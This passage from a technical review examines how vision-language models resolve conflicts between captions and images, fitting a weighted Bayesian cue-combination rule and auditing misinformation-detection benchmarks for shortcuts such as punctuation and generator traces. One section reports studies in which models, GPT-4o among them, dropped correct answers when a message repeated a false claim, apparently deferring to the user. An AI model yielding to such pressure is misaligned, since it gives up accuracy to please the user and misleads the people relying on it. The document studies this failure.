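| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet. Across the ten models and four tasks, the ratio was above 50% in 23 of 40 combinations. On the web pages, where the wrong text was a false brand name inserted in the page's code, seven of the ten models mostly followed the screenshot.

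Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Model size mattered somewhat more. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT followed wrong text about photographs 67.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Models also followed the text more when it came before the image.

The ratio can understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29.2%, but the wrong texts cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%.

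In some settings, images mislead models more than text does. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, on simulated social-media feeds of genuine images that together suggested something false. The models accepted the falsehood more often when they saw only the images than when they saw the full feeds, which included captions. But these captions were accurate, so they may have helped simply by supplying details that the images left open. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have followed the captions or the images if they had contradicted each other.

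### Deriving the cue-combination rule

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) accounts for both outcomes with a single rule from research on human perception. When two senses disagree, people tend to rely more on whichever gives the clearer signal.

In their experiments, a question comes with a passage that supports one answer and an image that supports another. For the question "What color is the sky?", the passage describes a gray, overcast sky and the image shows a blue one. The model's preference is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, given both sources:

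L = ln [P(gray | text, image) / P(blue | text, image)]

A positive L favors gray. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, splits L into two parts:

L = ln [P(text, image | gray) / P(text, image | blue)] + ln [P(gray) / P(blue)]

The first part measures how much better the passage and image together fit a gray sky than a blue one. The second part is the prior, the model's preference before it receives either source.

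The next step assumes that the passage and the image are independent once the true color is fixed, like the reports of two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other. Their probabilities then multiply, so the logarithms add:

L = prior + E(text) + E(image)

Here E(text) is ln [P(text | gray) / P(text | blue)], and E(image) is the same expression with the image in place of the text. When the text and image conflict, E(text) is normally positive and E(image) negative.

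Barua and colleagues calculate E(text) and E(image) from simpler runs, since they can't read either one directly from a VLM. Asking the question with neither source gives the prior. When the model gets the question with only the passage, its log-odds equal the prior plus E(text) by Bayes' rule, so subtracting the prior leaves E(text). A run with only the image gives E(image) in the same way. A fourth run, with both sources, gives the L that the rule has to predict.

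For example, suppose the log-odds of gray are −1 with the question alone, 4 with the passage and −4 with the image. Then E(text) is 5 and E(image) is −3, so the predicted L is −1 + 5 − 3 = 1, a 73% probability of gray. Adding 4 and −4 would give 0, because that counts the prior of −1 twice.

A real model may respond more or less strongly to a source when the other one is present. The final rule therefore gives each source a weight, w:

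L = prior + w(text) × E(text) + w(image) × E(image)

The evidence terms vary by example, while the weights stay the same for a given model and dataset. This separates two reasons a model might follow the text. The passage may supply stronger evidence, or the model may give textual evidence more weight.

Barua and colleagues score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. The difference between two such averages only approximates a log-odds, which affects all four measurements.

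### Blur, word noise and rival rules

To test the rule, Barua and colleagues varied how clear the image and the passage were. They tested four open models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, on 2,765 conflicts involving scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes such as traffic. They blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. This gave 36 combinations of blur and word replacement for each example.

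The models' preferences mostly shifted gradually toward the clearer source. Qwen3.5-4B was an exception on documents, where the mildest blur moved its preference from the image to the text, presumably because even slight blur makes small print unreadable.

The researchers fitted the two weights using only the 11 combinations in which at least one source was intact. They then predicted the other 25, in which both were degraded, on examples they had not used for fitting. The table shows R², the share of variation in L that each rule accounts for, averaged over the three datasets.

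| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add both sources, each with weight 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add both with fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights, plus a term for E(text) × E(image) | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights, plus a free prior weight and constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

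The first rule ignores the weaker source, and its poor fit suggests that the models blend the two sources. Fitted weights greatly improve the prediction, but the additions in the last two rows barely help. When Barua and colleagues damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and rewriting the passages so that they supported their answers less clearly, the old weights predicted almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² differing by at most 0.021.

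The rule describes Gemma3 less well than the other models, and for Qwen3.5 the prior had only 53–66% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. The rule also predicts answer probabilities, which don't always match the answer a model writes after reasoning. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choice agreed with the sign of L in 75–82% of cases, excluding those where the choice changed with the order of the options. Versions with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave similar results, but the study doesn't cover the largest commercial models.

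### How text wins with a smaller weight

On the everyday photographs from the VQAv2 dataset, text contributed about 1.14 times as much as images, even though Qwen3.5 gave text a weight of only 0.426, compared with 0.756 for images. This is because the text evidence was stronger. With clean inputs it averaged 6.13, compared with −3.01 for images, which makes it 2.03 times as large in magnitude. Multiplying weight by evidence gives contributions of 2.61 for text and 2.28 for images, also in magnitude.

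The average prior was −0.15, so the predicted log-odds for an average pair come to 2.61 − 2.28 − 0.15 = 0.18. This is about a 55% probability of the text's answer, hardly blind faith. The same calculation gives quite different results for the other three models on these photographs:

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text contribution ÷ image contribution | Predicted log-odds of the text's answer |
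|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1.04 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.45 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.62 | 2.83 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.14 | 0.18 |

Gemma3 favored the text most, even though it weighted the two sources almost equally. Its preference came mainly from stronger evidence in the text. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. The passages state their answers outright, while a model has to infer an image's answer from what it shows.

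Much of the text preference that Deng and colleagues found could have the same cause. Their study also used texts that stated an answer outright, and Barua and colleagues took their document and photograph passages from it. A high text preference ratio therefore doesn't show that a model underweights images.

### What the rule predicts for a swap

The rule gives a definite prediction for a question such as "Which city does this picture show?" Suppose the flood caption names the second city, while a road sign in the old photograph names the first. Assume also that the caption and the photograph each provide evidence of average strength for Qwen3.5 on everyday photographs, and that each one's replacement is equally strong evidence for the other city.

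| Pair | Log-odds of the second city | Probability of the second city |
|---|---|---|
| Original caption and photograph | 2.61 − 2.28 − 0.15 = 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Caption now names the first city | −2.61 − 2.28 − 0.15 = −5.04 | 0.006 |
| Sign in the photograph now names the second city | 2.61 + 2.28 − 0.15 = 4.74 | 0.991 |

Swapping the caption moves the log-odds by 5.22, and swapping the image moves them by 4.56. The caption has the larger effect despite its smaller weight because it carries more evidence. Slightly blurring the road sign would reduce the effect of the image swap but not that of the caption swap.

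Swapping photographs of two similar streets with no legible signs would barely change E(image), so the answer would stay the same even if the model gave images a very high weight. A tester who sees no change after an image swap can therefore run the model on each photograph alone. If those answers also stay the same, the model has detected no relevant difference between the photographs. If they change, the new evidence had too little weight to change the original answer, or the caption outweighed it.

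An imbalance in evidence might also contribute to the gap in DeceptionDecoded between changed captions and changed images. But that experiment didn't measure what each source contributed alone, and it required a different kind of answer.

### Tasks and legibility

The balance between text and image also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) created two kinds of conflict and then degraded one source at a time. In the first kind, the image showed a written arithmetic problem and the text contained a different one, so the model's answer revealed which problem it had solved. The second kind paired a chart with a written report that gave a different answer to the same question. They labeled the inputs "Source A" and "Source B" and alternated the labels so that neither input seemed like the main one.

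They measured how far the preference moved toward the intact source when the other became hard to read, using average log-probability per token. These are the median shifts for three of the six open models, with the arithmetic results from the larger of two problem sets:

| Model | Arithmetic, image degraded | Arithmetic, text degraded | Charts, chart degraded | Charts, report degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
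| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |

On arithmetic, five of the six models moved clearly more when the text was degraded. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed little difference on this problem set and the opposite pattern on the other set. On charts, all six moved more when the chart was degraded. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also showed the chart pattern in their answers.

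Blurring an image and corrupting text may do different amounts of damage, so Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the shifts for how much accuracy the model lost when it had only the blurred image or only the corrupted text. The reversal remained after this adjustment and also when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, so it doesn't require bars or axes.

Under the cue-combination rule, the size of a shift is the source's weight multiplied by the evidence it loses. If the damage removed most of the arithmetic image's evidence, LLaVA-OneVision's shift of 0.02 would mean that the legible image contributed almost nothing. Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate weight and evidence separately, so their experiment can't show which of the two was low. The tasks also differ in more than the kind of image, since the two arithmetic sources pose different problems while the chart and report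 address the same question.

The weights a misinformation detector gives to the caption and the image, when measured on charts, may not apply to news photographs. The tester should also use images of the quality that people post, since a model that follows a sharp photograph over its caption could follow the caption when the image is a compressed screenshot.

### Text that argues for a false answer

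In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how VLMs respond when text argues against an image. To build their dataset, ConText-VQA, they took 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 of their VLMs had answered correctly and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages in favor of a wrong option. For a picture of a bird in flight, one message claimed that the bird's wings were folded and the picture had no motion blur, so the bird must be sitting. Other messages repeated the false answer insistently, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion.

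After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. These are the accuracies of the four commercial models:

| Model | Repetition | Argument | Claimed expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o changed its answer far more often when a message simply repeated a false claim than when it argued for the claim. Repetition adds no information about the picture, so evidence can't easily explain the difference. The messages addressed the model directly, as a user correcting it in conversation would, and GPT-4o may have deferred to the user. A caption in a post is material for the model to examine, so the figures may overstate how easily captions would sway it. A comparison with equally insistent messages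 in favor of the right answer would help separate the effect of the false claim from the model's general readiness to revise its answer under pressure.

Zhang and colleagues also measured confidence as the probability of the answer's token. InternVL3-8B received up to four messages per question. Even when it kept the right answer throughout, the share of questions on which it was more than 99% confident fell from 84.9% to 38.8%. When it switched to a wrong option, that option had almost always started with a probability below 25%, but 28.7% of these options ended in the highest confidence band. The study didn't ask the models to state their confidence, and stated confidence might have changed differently.

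A system prompt telling the model to examine the image carefully raised the commercial models' average accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points. It helped GPT-4o-mini most against repetition, but accuracy there was still only 33.2%.

### False captions on scientific figures

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) used false captions instead of messages, which is closer to a misleading image-caption pair. They added two or three plausible false claims to the captions of 100 scientific charts and asked eight VLMs to describe what each chart showed. A model's resistance score is the share of false claims on which its description followed the chart instead of the caption.

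GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.89, Llama 4 Maverick 0.74 and Phi-4 Multimodal 0.05. Phi-4 followed the caption on 95% of the false claims. Larger models did not always score higher. The Qwen3-VL models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 0.43, 0.30 and 0.54. The two leading models are newer than those Deng and colleagues studied, and the scores of these newer models suggest that strong models can now follow a chart despite a false caption most of the time.

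Another experiment put the false claim in a question. Some questions stated a wrong number, while others presupposed something the chart didn't contain, such as a benchmark line. A caption can also presuppose a claim, as "The damage from this morning's flood" does with the date. Oamen and colleagues conclude that presupposed falsehoods are the hardest to resist for all eight models, but their scores show this for only five. Llama 4 Maverick scored lower on presupposed elements (0.63) than on wrong numbers (0.76), while GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on presupposed elements (0.77) than on wrong numbers (0.75).

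A model can get a high resistance score without noticing that the caption contradicts the chart. If it ignored the caption and described the chart accurately, it would score 1.0.

### Why a match verdict needs a different rule

A model can identify the city in a photograph from the caption alone or from a road sign alone, but it needs both the caption and the photograph to judge whether they match. A caption that names the second city is correct beside one photograph and wrong beside another, so on its own it should provide almost no evidence about whether the pair matches. The same is true of the photograph. If both evidence terms are zero, the cue-combination rule reduces to the prior and predicts the same verdict for every pair.

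If one source does contain a clue, such as sensational wording, the rule predicts different verdicts for different pairs. But the rule is still additive, and no additive rule can get all four crossed pairs right.

Suppose a caption naming the second city supplies evidence of 6 for that city, and a caption naming the first supplies −6. The two photographs supply 3 and −3. The pairs then give these totals and products:

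| Caption and photograph | Match? | E(text) + E(image) | E(text) × E(image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the second city | Yes | 9 | 18 |
| Caption second, photograph first | No | 3 | −18 |
| Caption first, photograph second | No | −3 | −18 |
| Both show the first city | Yes | −9 | 18 |

The totals work well for naming the city, since a positive total favors the second city and a negative total favors the first. But no cutoff on the totals separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. The product separates them easily because it is negative whenever the image and the caption point to different cities.

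Barua and colleagues tested a product term of this kind, and it improved the fit by at most 0.001. But their questions asked for things like a color or the brand of a pair of skis, which don't require comparing text with images, so the result doesn't show that VLMs can't make such comparisons. A tester could instead ask a model whether pairs match, then fit the rule to its verdicts with and without the product term, using the evidence that the caption and the image each give about the city. If the model compares the two, the product term should improve the fit much more than it did in the earlier test.

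### Confusing the caption with the image

Comparing two sources also requires keeping track of which detail came from which. If a model attributes the city named in the caption to the photograph, it will find no mismatch. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested this ability in 11 open VLMs by pairing images with unrelated captions and asking the models to report what was in the image or the caption. They scored each model by how much more often it described the requested source than the other, from 1 for always right to −1 for always wrong.

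Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B almost always described the right source. Many smaller models often mixed the sources up, and InstructBLIP-7B described the wrong source more often than the right one.

Three of the strongest models depended on labels to identify the caption. Prompts normally mark where the image begins and ends and introduce the caption with the word "Caption". When Hua and colleagues removed or swapped these markers, the models could still report the image well, but their scores for reporting the caption fell to about zero, the level of chance. An unlabeled caption looks like any other sentence in the prompt, whereas an image is distinct from text even without markers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had little trouble when the question asked about the "text" instead of the "caption", but removing the markers again caused a large drop when the question asked about the "document".

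Testers can reduce this risk by labeling the caption clearly and using the same label in the question. Source confusion is another reason to keep the order and labels the same before and after a swap.

Source confusion might also help explain why some models in DeceptionDecoded identified an accurate caption as the problem when the problem was in the image. A tester could check this by having the same model report the contents of the caption and the image separately before asking whether they conflict.

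### Consistency and conflict across the layers

Hua and colleagues also looked for where a model stores information about the source. They trained small vectors that made the model report the wrong source when added to its internal values. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this worked almost every time when they added the vectors at the markers in early and middle layers. It worked less well in later layers, probably because the model had already used the information by then.

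Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection*, built a detector that draws on many layers. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to classify news posts as real or fake. Their system, called MLCCD, then takes one vector for the text and one for the image at each layer. It combines them in two ways:

- For consistency, it multiplies the vectors element by element and also averages them.
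- For conflict, it subtracts one from the other and keeps both the signed and the absolute differences.

Two networks, one for consistency and one for conflict, then select four layers each, and the selection can vary from post to post. A final classifier combines the results. Multiplication and absolute differences let the detector represent how the text and image relate to each other, which a simple sum cannot do.

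On Pheme, a set of posts about news events, MLCCD classified 93.25% of 385 test posts correctly. When Qian and colleagues used a single network to choose layers for both consistency and conflict, accuracy fell to 91.69%, the same as the trained Qwen model without MLCCD. This suggests that choosing layers separately for consistency and conflict helps, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only six posts and accuracy alone can't show at which layer a particular conflict first appears.

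Their test with edited captions is more informative. They took images from 100 real posts and wrote an accurate description of each with help from GPT-6.1 Sol. They then made 400 minimal caption swaps, each changing one short stretch of a description to make the description false. As controls, they made 400 edits of the same kind that kept the meaning, along with 100 full paraphrases.

| Edited caption | Number | Trained Qwen model calls it fake | MLCCD calls it fake |
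|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 100 | 23 | 50 |
| Wrong scene | 100 | 23 | 52 |
| Wrong event | 100 | 14 | 34 |
| Wrong claim | 100 | 14 | 33 |
| Harmless edit | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 100 | 0 | 0 |

MLCCD caught 169 of the 400 false captions, and the trained Qwen model caught 74. Neither raised a false alarm on the controls, so instability can't explain the changed verdicts. Both models missed most of the false captions despite judging more than 91% of the ordinary test posts correctly. Small edits were the hardest to catch. MLCCD detected 35.8% of the false captions when the edit covered at most 5% of the text and 52.1% when it covered 10–20%.

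Qian and colleagues then replaced the image to find out whether MLCCD was using it. They took the log-odds of "fake" for each false caption and subtracted the log-odds for its harmless counterpart, with the same image beside both. The average difference was 4.84 with the original image and 0.96 with a plain gray one. They could supply a photograph from an unrelated event for 256 of the 400 captions, and for those the average difference fell from 4.70 with the original image to 1.02 with the unrelated photograph.

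If the judge were additive, changing the caption would shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the image, and the difference would have stayed at 4.84. It fell to 0.96, which is direct evidence of an interaction between caption and image. MLCCD responded to the false details largely because they conflicted with that particular picture. The remaining difference of about 1 presumably comes from the wording, since the false versions may sound slightly less natural or more like fake news.

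Despite this strong average response, MLCCD flagged fewer than half of the false captions, probably because many started from very low log-odds. For example, if a harmless caption has log-odds of −6, the detector gives it a 0.2% chance of being fake, and adding 4.84 raises that to only about 24%. Qian and colleagues tested the image replacements only on MLCCD, so their results don't show how much an ordinary VLM's response to the same edits depends on the picture.

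## Right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

The gray-image test showed that MLCCD's scores depended on the picture, but few published scores come with such a test. A detector can do well by learning a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a test set without bearing on whether the pair is misleading. The false captions may have a distinctive style, an image generator may have left traces, or the caption and image may simply be less alike than usual. The right swap can expose each of these:

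| Cue | Swap | Correct verdict after the swap | Verdict from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of false captions | Keep "second city, this morning" and use a photograph that clearly shows that flood | "Not misleading" | "Misleading" |
| Generator traces | In an accurate pair, have the generator recolor one parked car | "Not misleading" | "Misleading" |
| Low similarity | Give the old flood photograph a caption about insurance claims | "Not misleading" | "Misleading" |
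| High similarity | In an accurate caption, change only the city | "Misleading" | "Not misleading" |

### Captions that give the label away

*NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) pairs each of 545 images from Nepali media with a true caption and a false one, mostly in Nepali and some in English. The text-only model mBERT reached a macro-F1 of 94.65 from the captions alone, compared with 94.56 for the best detector that used both image and caption.

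Most of the signal came from punctuation. Of the true captions, 97.8% ended in a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a Nepali sentence, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. A simple classifier given only features such as punctuation, digits and the share of each script scored 92.5. For 469 of the images, Khatiwada had copied both captions word for word from fact-checking articles. These articles presumably quote the false claim as a fragment and explain the truth in full sentences.

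When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the models, mBERT fell to 73.90 and the combined detector to 72.58. The wording evidently still held some clues, but adding the image didn't make up for the lost punctuation. The most direct evidence came from swapping the test images between pairs or replacing them with black ones, which changed at most one of the combined detector's 228 verdicts in any run.

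Every image in this collection appears once with each label, so the image alone can't reveal the label. A detector could still have checked the caption against the image, but the caption's punctuation was a much easier cue to learn. Many of the images were screenshots of fact-checkers' graphics instead of the original photographs, so they may have offered little to compare with the caption.

### VERITE's balanced pairs

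*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar problems in two older test sets. On VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets with images, an image-only model was right 83.7% of the time, and adding the text lowered this to 80.5% at best. In one example, the model given both called an image true with its own caption and with two unrelated ones. On COSMOS, a set of news captions and fact-checked claims, a caption-only model reached 72.6%, compared with 66.9% for the better of two models that also used the image.

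To address this problem, the researchers built VERITE, a new set of 1,000 pairs based on articles by the fact-checkers Snopes and Reuters. For example, VERITE pairs a photograph of a railway bridge that collapsed near Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020 with a true caption and with a false one that places the collapse in the 2022 war in Ukraine. It also pairs the true caption with a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile. The researchers removed words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", and rewrote the false captions to match the grammar of the true ones.

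This removed most of the advantage of looking at only the caption or only the image. Models had to sort pairs into true, miscaptioned (the caption is false) and out of context (the photograph is the wrong one), so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Caption-only models scored between 33.1% and 43.7%, depending on their training data, and image-only models scored between 33.2% and 37.5%. The best model given both scored 52.1%, which is still poor.

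But the balancing is incomplete, because the false caption and the photograph from Chile never appear in a true pair. An additive judge that gave both a high score could therefore get all three pairs right without comparing caption and image. To prevent this, a tester could write a true caption for the Chilean photograph and use it with both pictures, which gives all four crossed pairs.

Some of the wording cue also remained after the rewriting. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only the true and miscaptioned pairs, one caption-only model was right 64.8% of the time. With the same training data, the two models that also saw the images scored 64.5% and 58.4%. This part of VERITE pairs each image with two captions, as the Nepali collection does. That design alone doesn't force a model to use the image; the captions must also be similar in style.

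### Traces of the generator

A model can detect an edited image without using its caption. *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2023) introduced a detector called HAMMER and DGM4, a set of 230,000 news image-caption pairs, about two thirds of them with an altered face, an altered caption or both. In tests on altered images, HAMMER's accuracy was 86.80% with the caption and 86.13% without it, so it probably relied on signs of editing in the picture. In tests on altered captions, removing the image made a larger difference, lowering accuracy from 87.39% to 72.17%.

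Generator traces could also affect a newer benchmark. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) pairs 4,406 news claims with their original photographs, and uses GPT-Image-1.5 to make a copy of each photograph with one detail changed, such as a flag or a street sign, so that it no longer fits the claim. Only the inconsistent copies went through the generator, so a detector could get every label right by recognizing generated pixels, without checking whether the image fits the claim.

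The detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on these pairs reached a macro-F1 of 94.88, compared with 58.90 for Qwen3-VL-4B, the model they started from. Two other results suggest that it learned more than the traces of one generator. It named the kind of detail that had changed in 89.76% of the inconsistent pairs, and it outperformed the other models on images from a generator absent from its training. But traces may be strongest around the changed detail, which would help the detector name it, and different generators may leave similar traces.

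A harmless edit would be a good control. If GPT-Image-1.5 replaces one plausible shop sign with another, the image stays consistent with the claim but contains the same kind of editing traces as a misleading edit. A detector that labels it inconsistent is probably responding to the editing. The opposite test uses a genuine photograph from the wrong country, which is inconsistent with the claim but has no editing traces.

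### Similarity instead of truth

A detector can also compare a caption with its image without checking whether the caption is true. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately simple baseline called MUSE to show how well a detector can do this way. MUSE takes the image, the caption, and one picture and one text found through web searches, and uses CLIP to score how similar each is to the others. A small classifier turns the six scores into a verdict.

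MUSE was right on 90.0% of NewsCLIPpings, the set of news captions with automatically retrieved wrong photographs. SNIFFER, a much more complicated system built around a large language model, had scored 88.4%. Even without the web results, MUSE reached 80.7% using only the similarity between image and caption. Luo and colleagues had filtered the NewsCLIPpings pairs to prevent this, but MUSE used a larger version of CLIP, whose similarity scores evidently still separated true pairs (median 0.27) from false ones (median 0.19).

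On VERITE, the same classifier did well with wrong photographs but not with false captions:

| VERITE pairs | Classified correctly by MUSE |
|---|---|
| True | 89.9% |
| Out of context | 70.8% |
| Miscaptioned | 12.4% |

Accuracy on the true and miscaptioned pairs together was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. A false caption written for a particular photograph usually describes most of it correctly, so its similarity to the photograph is nearly as high as a true caption's (a median of 0.29, compared with 0.31 for true captions).

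The web results could even be misleading. In NewsCLIPpings, a close match between the caption and the text found online was a sign of a true pair, but in VERITE, the match was closer for miscaptioned pairs (0.46) than for true ones (0.32). This is presumably because searches for a well-known false claim find articles that repeat it to debunk it.

Similarity depends on the image and caption together, so it can produce an interaction. A detector that uses only similarity may pass the four-pair test if one photograph shows a flood and the other a football match. It would probably fail with two floods in different cities, because the image and caption would be about equally similar in all four pairs. Photographs of the same kind of event are therefore a better test of whether the detector checks facts.

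### Training on generated miscaptions

If detectors learn shortcuts from crude training data, training them on more realistic falsehoods might help. Earlier methods often made false captions by swapping names, which could produce a caption that placed the Indian parliament in Bangladesh. In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) instead had the VLM LLaVA-1.6 rewrite true news captions so that they misrepresented the photograph. One rewritten caption described people fleeing a flood as "enjoying a leisurely swim in the flooded streets".

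To choose the prompts, the researchers tested how well LLaVA could tell the resulting captions from true ones. Captions from the prompt "Create fake news based on the image" were too easy to detect, and LLaVA was right 81.0% of the time. It was right only 42.5% of the time with a prompt that just asked for a caption, but mostly because that prompt produced ordinary descriptions instead of falsehoods. The researchers kept four prompts with detection rates between 57% and 75%.

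LLaVA also tended to pad its captions, so many false captions were longer than the true ones. The researchers tried discarding pairs in which the false caption was longer by more than a set number of characters. Detectors trained without a limit did best on the generated test captions, but those trained with a ten-character limit did best on VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, even though that limit left only 27.8% of the data. Detectors trained on the longer captions had probably learned to recognize LLaVA's padding.

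Their own detector, LAMAR, also tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the true caption and uses the result as an extra input. On VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, it scored 66.0% after training on the new captions, compared with 61.2% and 59.8% after training on two older synthetic collections. But the caption-only model from 2023 had scored 64.8% on the same test, only about eight of the 676 pairs fewer than LAMAR's best result.

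In the three-way test, LAMAR recognized 18.1% of the miscaptioned pairs after training on CHASMA, an earlier collection that attaches misleading Reddit captions to news photographs, and 58.6% after training on the new captions. But the share of true pairs it classified correctly fell from 89.6% to 58.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, from 53.2% to 54.2%, which means much of the improvement on miscaptioned pairs came from LAMAR labeling more captions false.

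### MiD-VLM and the DGM4+ scores

These problems make high scores hard to interpret. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026), for example, describes a detector that was right on 96.13% of the validation pairs. The detector feeds features from two image encoders, one of which also encodes the caption, into the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B. It then gives a verdict, names the type of manipulation and marks the misleading words. Training took about six minutes on four GPUs and adjusted about 0.12% of the VLM's parameters.

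The pairs come from *DGM4+* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025), which extends DGM4 with 5,000 news-style pictures made by an image generator. The pictures show people in absurd settings, such as a teacher calmly addressing students on Mars. In 2,000 pairs, the caption describes the picture. In 1,500, it has an added emotional clause, such as "appears anxious", and in the other 1,500 it describes an unrelated person, action and place.

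Prasad and Chakravarthi set their result beside HAMMER's, which seems to collapse from 93.19% on DGM4 to 19.10% on DGM4+. The figures measure different things:

| Detector and data | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HAMMER, DGM4 | 93.19 | AUROC: how often a manipulated pair gets a higher score than an unaltered one |
| HAMMER, DGM4 | 86.39 | Accuracy |
| HAMMER, DGM4+ | 19.10 | Accuracy when every pair counts as manipulated |
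| MiD-VLM, DGM4+ | 96.13 | Accuracy on a mixture of "authentic" and manipulated pairs |

The comparison in *MiD-VLM* lists HAMMER's accuracy as 93.19 and its F1 as 86.39, but the original HAMMER paper reports 93.19 as AUROC and 86.39 as accuracy. The 19.10% is the share of pairs that HAMMER flagged, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. HAMMER, which was trained on altered faces and captions, missed most of these impossible scenes, but this result doesn't show how MiD-VLM would compare with it on the same task.

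The two tests seem to differ on which pairs count as manipulated. Prasad and Chakravarthi used the scoring formula from the *DGM⁴+ Challenge on Global Scene Inconsistency Detection* (2026), whose rules label authentic pairs "origin". Singh and colleagues use the same word for captions that describe the picture. MiD-VLM's training set has 1,400 authentic pairs and 1,050 of each manipulated type. These counts are exactly 70% of the sizes of the three groups in DGM4+. The "authentic" pairs therefore appear to be generated scenes with accurate descriptions, including ones like the teacher on Mars. If so, a detector that got all of MiD-VLM's labels right would score only 60% on HAMMER's test.

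Both classes contain generated pictures, so generator traces probably didn't help MiD-VLM much. The captions are a bigger concern. Singh and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write the accurate descriptions without names or locations. Other captions, apparently the swapped ones, came from templates that drew on a list of more than 10,000 cities. A classifier based only on the presence of a city or an emotional clause might do very well, but Prasad and Chakravarthi report no caption-only baseline.

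The fast training fits this explanation. MiD-VLM reached 93.20% after one pass through the data, and on the Nepali captions, mBERT needed only 94 training pairs to score 94.47. But Prasad and Chakravarthi suggest that a capable VLM might also learn quickly because it can already compare pictures with descriptions. Swapping the image could help decide between these explanations. If the detector still labels an accurate description of the teacher on Mars "authentic" beside a picture of a mayor in a volcano, it is judging the caption alone.

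One of the paper's experiments raises a similar question about the images. With features from DINOv2, an encoder that takes only images as input, the detector reached an F1 of 0.9073, compared with about 0.75 for always answering "manipulated". The paper doesn't make clear whether Qwen2-VL also received the caption directly. If it didn't, the detector could predict most of the labels from the images alone.

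### What the missing words show

MiD-VLM marked no misleading words in 207 of the 446 manipulated validation pairs, yet its accuracy and F1 imply that it missed only about nine manipulated pairs and wrongly flagged about 20 authentic ones. It therefore gave the right verdict on roughly 190 or more manipulated pairs without marking any misleading words. (The paper's class counts add up to 700 pairs, but the published accuracies fit the stated total of 750, so the figure of 254 authentic pairs is probably a slip for 304.)

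This doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The part of the network that marks words works from a single summary of the whole pair, which may not preserve each word's position. It also marks only words that score above 0.3, so a lower threshold might have produced marks in more captions.

The 207 missed captions probably contained few misleading words each. The F1 for marking words was 0.8375. If this score pools the words from all captions, the detector found at least 72% of the misleading words, so the missed captions held at most 28%. Short emotional clauses would fit this pattern, since a swapped caption has many more words to mark. But marking the right words wouldn't prove that the detector had used the picture either, because "appears anxious" at the end of a caption stands out even without the picture.

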